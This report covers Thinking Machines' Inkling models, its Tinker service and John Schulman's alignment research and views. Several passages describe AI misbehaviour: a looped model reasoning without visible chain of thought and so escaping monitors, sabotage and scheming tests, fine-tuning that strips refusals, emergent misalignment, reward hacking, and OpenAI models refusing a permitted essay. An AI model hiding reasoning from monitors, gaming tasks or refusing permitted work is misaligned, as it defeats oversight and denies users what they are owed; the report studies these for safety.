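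On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Inkling 2 Small solved 72.1 per cent, compared with 68.5 for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 77.0 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The Korean post points out that the new model card lists 17 results missing from the announcement, including two coding tests on which Inkling 2 Small scored below both DeepSeek's model and a small GLM model. The announcement therefore gives a somewhat flattering picture. The new model also no longer accepts audio input, which makes it a less obvious choice to pair with the interaction models.

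Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November, this time with open weights from the start. It has 26.4 billion parameters and needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. The company made the model "looped" to get more out of its small size. Its 24 layers form four blocks, and each token passes once through the first and last blocks and three times through the middle two. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reported the company's finding that a version without loops was 7.5 per cent cheaper to train but needed 140 per cent more computation in use to perform as well.

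The independent results are good for an open model of its size. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gave it 20 points, level with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, at $0.59 per task compared with Qwen's $3.53. (The firm has evidently rescaled its index since July, because Inkling 2 Small far surpasses the first Inkling with only 31 points.) But OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at $0.15 per task, so a customer who just wants cheap answers has little reason to choose Mini.

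Looping poses a safety problem because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and a looped model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) measured the effect on a research version with an adjustable number of loops. Without written reasoning, that model could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. With more loops, its chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible, and it did not commit more sabotage in tests. Tasks of 37 seconds leave little room for hidden planning, but the results for Mini don't rule out that a much larger looped model could manage far longer ones. The company also released the research version so others can check the findings.

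### Income and use

Thinking Machines charges by the token for training on Tinker, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*, and also charges for running models. Mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At that price, two trillion output tokens would bring in $1 million.

Other companies can sell access to the open models without paying Thinking Machines, and several, including Together AI and Fireworks, offered Inkling from its first day. Sacra, a research firm, argues that customers will pay for convenience and control even when the weights are free. That is plausible for the biggest models. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) gives the memory needed to run Inkling at full precision as 2 terabytes, or eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and fine-tuning it takes more. The argument is weaker for a model that fits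 on a laptop.

Evidence of use is mostly anecdotal. Tinker's early users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, according to Built In. In March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic described its work with Tinker in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post on Thinking Machines Lab's website. Mantic used Tinker to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. The model's score on a forecasting benchmark rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models of the time. The post shows the kind of specialised job Tinker is meant for, though it is not neutral evidence because it is a customer's success story published by the seller.

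Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4* shows that the hosting company withdrew Inkling on 30 October 2026, after three and a half months, and recommended Nemotron 3 Ultra instead. The withdrawal is one small sign of weak demand for Inkling. Built In noted that Tinker still takes considerable expertise in machine learning, so for now the people who can use it to adapt a model to their own needs and values are mostly developers and researchers.

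## Schulman's alignment work and views since the move

In October 2025, the month Thinking Machines launched Tinker, Schulman also published alignment research with people from Anthropic. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions and gaps in model specs, one of the interests listed in Schulman's Stanford biography. Jifan Zhang led the study as a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Two other co-authors worked at Anthropic and one at Constellation, an AI safety research centre.

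The experiments used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's spec, so they took place after Schulman had left Anthropic. A joint project is better evidence of a friendly parting than the warm statements both sides made in February. It also shows that he continued some alignment research in his new job, though he is the fourth of five authors and his share of this study is unclear.

### Looking for faults in a model spec

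A spec can require a model to respect users' wishes and avoid harm without specifying what to do when the two conflict. To find such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. The models also wrote two variants of each request, in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. After discarding failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them distinct enough to draw different behaviour from models.

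One request was about whether an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas should charge the poor areas less, a choice that involves weighing social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 strongly favored lower prices in the poor areas, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and a model then matched each real answer to a point on the scale. The measure of disagreement was

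D = max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Suppose six models scored 5 on social equity and the other six scored 1. The standard deviation would be 2. If half had scored 3 and half 4, it would be only 0.5. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so at that level at least two models are three points apart, which is the distance from strong support to neutrality.

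At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement was a sign of faults in a spec. They used OpenAI's, the only detailed spec public at the time, and had three models from different companies judge the five OpenAI models' answers against it. The majority decided, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted against the answer.

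All five models failed on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 per cent of requests that divided OpenAI's models, a rate nearly five times as high. In a separate comparison, the rate was 9.7 per cent for the most divisive requests and 0.7 per cent for the least divisive, a ratio of more than 13. The study's main claim, that violations are 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagree, is based on these two comparisons. The higher ratio is in large part due to the very low baseline of 0.7 per cent.

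The reasoning behind the test is that if five answers differ widely, at least one should comply, unless the spec leaves no acceptable answer. In the pricing example, answers on both sides broke the spec because each took a stance, and OpenAI tells its models to be objective and have no agenda. The researchers argue that no truly neutral position may exist on such a question. But an answer that set out both cases without choosing might well have passed, and then the fault would lie with the models rather than the spec. Other examples are more convincing. For instance, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, and it can be impossible to do both when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses.

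The judges were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 objected to 48 per cent of the answers and OpenAI's o3 to 36 per cent. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of highly divisive requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers treat the judges' disputes as further evidence that the spec is vague. Their examples support this, but some disputes may be the result of bad judging.

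In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they took the study's values from Claude's conversations and relied mainly on Claude models to measure disagreement. They also accepted that differences in training data, not only gaps in specs, can make models behave differently. The method also works badly where models share a habit. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec puts no topic off limits, so there was little disagreement to reveal the problem.

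### Decentralized alignment

Zhang and colleagues wanted developers to write clearer specs. Nine months later, in the July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, Schulman's company, Thinking Machines, argued that one spec, however clear, should not govern everyone's models. The company called its position "decentralized alignment". The essay is a company statement, so its arguments are not necessarily all Schulman's. He wrote a separate post about the instincts behind the company's founding.

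Thinking Machines begins by arguing that much knowledge is local and tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to write it down. A chef working on a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display uses know-how that an outsider can't easily see. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because planners cannot gather such knowledge from everyone who holds it. The company expects a centralised AI to have the same trouble, except in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant facts are hidden.

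But Hayek's planners had to gather the knowledge in one place. A model trained in one place can run in a million shops and learn about each from its sales records and staff. It needs local information, but the shopkeeper doesn't need to own or retrain the weights. The company's own interaction models depend on this, since they are meant to let people correct a model as it works. The premise is a better argument for models that retain what they learn on the job, and fine-tuning is one way to achieve that.

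The company also says that values are scattered among individuals and hard to combine. That is persuasive for taste, tone and business strategy, but much less so for rules that protect other people, because the user's wishes are not the only ones that count. In the spec study, every model, whichever company had trained it, refused more often when a request involved child grooming, and few people would want customers to set that limit for themselves.

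Thinking Machines' best argument is that even a well-run centre that sets the values of everyone's AI "becomes a locus of power to be captured". It also cites the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on people's work, and would have less reason to do so if AI did most of it. The company also complains that each lab trains its next flagship model on the outputs and judgments of its last one, so that every user gets the same inherited character.

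A few companies decide how most AI behaves, but their models differ more than complaints about sameness suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models put ethical responsibility first more often than other companies' models, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth. Users can already choose between these characters, even if they cannot make their own.

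Thinking Machines also does what it criticises. It trained Inkling partly on other models' answers and Inkling-Small partly on Inkling's judgments. A customer who fine-tunes either model starts with whatever traits that model inherited. According to *Lessons from John Schulman*, a collection of paraphrases from his talks and interviews, Schulman said in 2026 that rivals' ability to copy a model's behaviour can counteract centralisation. If he is right, there would be less reason to worry about a single centre, though copies would spread the same values.

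Finally, the company argues that values must go into the weights. It says that users who can influence a model only through a prompt change its surface while "the deeper habits remain". Making the core easy to change by prompt would be unsafe, because attackers could keep trying until they found words that worked.

The company cites no experiment for the claim about prompts. There is evidence that training changes a model more deeply than prompting does, sometimes more than intended. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* treats it as an open question whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause this by accident. A business that trained a model on its own records might therefore change the model's behaviour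 in ways it did not intend.

Schulman's spec study raises a further difficulty, because it found contradictions in OpenAI's spec despite the company's large staff and years of experience. A small business that decided how its own model should behave would face the same conflicts with far fewer people to notice them. It would at least have a narrower range of requests to plan for. Thinking Machines could also offer tools for testing specs, but the July essay doesn't mention any.

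### If AI becomes far more capable than people

Nikola Jurkovic objected that the essay assumes away vastly superhuman AI. That assumption is central because the case for human participation rests on people knowing things that AI can't easily learn. A system far more capable than any person might learn a chef's skill by watching, or not need it. The exceptions could then spread from chess and mathematics to most kinds of work. Thinking Machines mentions a future in which AI does most valuable work alone but presents it as something people can choose to avoid. Competition between companies or countries might limit that choice.

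Schulman discussed the limits of current models on a panel with two other researchers on 11 September 2026. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked them to imagine that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might excel at anything people turned into a test but still fail to cope with the real world, though he thought this unlikely.

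Schulman agreed with Millidge's account and added that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its biggest weaknesses, particularly poor judgment and an inability to check its own work, then hold back the whole job. He said people greet a new model as artificial general intelligence, then find after about a month that it "starts to feel dumb", and that this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. Research had not yet accelerated explosively, he said, because a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive.

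These remarks only partly answer Jurkovic. They give a reason why vastly superhuman AI might take longer to arrive, and the essay's advice could be sound until then. But Schulman was explaining a scenario that Patel had asked him to assume, not predicting it, and he said it was hard to know how many more cycles there would be. Developers are also trying to fix poor judgment and weak self-checking, and his answer doesn't imply that human knowledge will stay out of AI's reach permanently.

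In a different defence, reported in *Lessons from John Schulman*, he argued on the same panel that people must keep deciding what they want from AI even if it does much of the technical work. That position doesn't depend on AI being weak, because it concerns who should decide rather than who knows more. But it doesn't explain how people would keep that authority. By Drago and Laine's reasoning, people whose work nobody needs would have little power to insist on it, and owning a fine-tuned model would add little.

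### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone who can change a model's values can also remove its safeguards. Thinking Machines conceded in the July essay that the power to shape a model is also "the power to shape it for ill". *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published after releasing Inkling-Small, gives a fuller reply. It accepts that publishing weights is irreversible and that nobody can rely on an open model to keep refusing harmful requests. Nvidia's documentation lists a score of 98.6 per cent for Inkling on StrongREJECT, a test of such refusals, but the score applies only to the model as originally released.

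The company therefore asked a narrower question: would its models make the world more dangerous than the open models already available? Its internal tests covered knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, the ability to use that knowledge, and harmful requests in 17 languages, in text, images and sound. It also named the four outside organisations that had tested Inkling before release:

| Tester | What it examined |
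|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and violations of the company's model spec |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

The most relevant check was of versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, since it measures what a determined user could get. In weapons and cyberattack tests, these versions performed about as well as existing open models. The outside testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase the danger, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of comparable models.

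The conclusion that release was unlikely to add material risk is plausible for models that trailed the best open ones, but the company published the findings only in general terms. Scale AI's part is also hard to repeat because the company keeps its model spec internal. Outsiders cannot examine that spec as Schulman and his co-authors examined OpenAI's.

If every developer compares its releases with what is already available, the least cautious one sets the standard for all. The comparison will also become harder to pass as Thinking Machines' models improve. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis put that model 18 points above Inkling-Small on its overall index and expected it to become the highest-scoring open model from outside China once the weights were public. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.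 It cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and asks whether society would be safer if everyone had such a model.

It proposes releasing models in stages. A small group could use a model first on the company's servers, and then the public could use it under monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning through Tinker would let customers adapt the model while the company could still watch for misuse and cut off access. Defenders would get time to patch their systems, and the company would publish the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. Inkling 2 Small followed this pattern in November, though Thinking Machines Lab planned only about a week between the model's launch on Tinker and the release of its weights. That is enough time to finish a round of tests, but hardly enough for defenders to prepare or for patterns of misuse to emerge.

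Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, but it has promised a more detailed framework. It is also interested in leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, so that users have less to unlock. Early studies by other researchers found that filtering lowered scores on hazardous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. The company recognises that a capable model might still work out what the filter had removed.

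In August 2026 Thinking Machines offered outside researchers grants of up to $50,000 to work on such problems. The topics include safeguards that survive further training, ways to strengthen cyber defence more than attack, and models that learn to score well without doing the task. The grants are paid in Tinker credits, which cost the company less than their face value and bring researchers to its product. But fine-tuning large models is expensive, so the credits are still useful, and they begin to provide the support for outside alignment research that the company promised at its launch. The company is also frank, in its list of topics, about how much of the safety case for customisable models remains unproven.

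### Honesty, human approval and agreement between labs

Schulman was interested in honest models well before the move. In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, according to *Lessons from John Schulman*, he proposed using reinforcement learning to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Thinking Machines trains its models in a similar way. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that Inkling-Small attempted 77 per cent of the questions and Inkling 2 Small attempted 53 per cent, but the share of all questions answered correctly rose slightly, from 32 to 34 per cent. The share answered wrongly therefore fell from about 45 to 19 per cent.

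He has said less about policy. In December 2025 he gave an interview to Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions* lists the interview's subjects, including the uncertain timing of artificial general intelligence and the difficulty of coordination between the major labs. He had raised both with Patel in May 2024, when he said that developers might have to slow down together.

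Decentralized alignment could make a pause harder, because a pause is easiest to arrange among a handful of companies, and weights cannot be recalled once a company has published them. The two aims are partly compatible. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they could accept limits on that training while customers adapted the resulting models. The companies would still have to agree on which models' weights to publish.

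Schulman has also proposed that an informed person should approve an AI system's most consequential actions, and accepted that this would slow the systems down and sacrifice some of their benefits. *Lessons from John Schulman* attributes the idea to a talk for FAR.AI but gives no date, so he may have held this view before he joined Thinking Machines. The company could require such approval for models on its own servers, but not for copies run by people who had downloaded the weights.
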